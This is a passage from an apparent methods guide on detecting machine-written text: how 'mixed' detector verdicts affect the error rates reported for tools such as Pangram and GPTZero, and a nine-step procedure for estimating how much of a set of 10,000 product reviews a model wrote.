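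The perfect score should also be treated with some caution. The students agreed very little when they worked alone, and reached their final labels after discussing the disputed texts with the other researchers. Nobody told them the correct answers, but the discussion may have given them hints.

Some commercial detectors have a "mixed" verdict, which, unlike "undecided", means that a person wrote part of the text and a model wrote the rest. How this verdict is counted can change a detector's error rates considerably. Epoch AI counted it as a miss, because a model had written each entire imitation. Counting it as a catch would have lowered Pangram's miss rate from 10.1% to 6.1%. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, counting "mixed" as machine-written clearly raised the false positive rates of Pangram and GPTZero.

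### A procedure for the 10,000 reviews

A researcher could combine these methods as follows.

1. Decide how to label a review that a person drafted and a model tidied. Decide also whether the project needs a label for each review or only the share of machine text.
2. Collect at least 600 reviews from before 2020, from the same site and for similar products. If a labeller flags none of the 600, its false positive rate is probably below 0.5%.
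3. Have several current models review the same products at similar lengths. Use simple prompts for some and real customers' reviews to imitate for others, then clean the human and machine texts in exactly the same way.
4. Train a simple classifier on length, punctuation and formatting alone. If it does much better than guessing, find the cause, fix it and try again.
5. Split the known-origin reviews in two, keeping each pair together. Use one half to set the cut-offs of a few labellers, including a dedicated detector, and the other half to measure their error rates for each kind of prompt.
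6. Run the best labeller on the 10,000 reviews. To estimate the share of machine text, apply the Rogan–Gladen correction and report an interval that includes the uncertainty in both error rates.
7. Have five experienced readers label a random sample of 400, which would cost about $4,000 at the rate Russell and colleagues paid. If their estimate differs greatly from the corrected one, look for a kind of review that the labeller or the readers get wrong.
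8. To build a detector, train it on the known-origin reviews. If model-written labels are needed to enlarge the training set, leave the doubtful reviews out of training but keep doubtful cases in the test set, and use only known-origin labels there.
9. Generate new test reviews whenever a major model comes out, and measure the error rates again.
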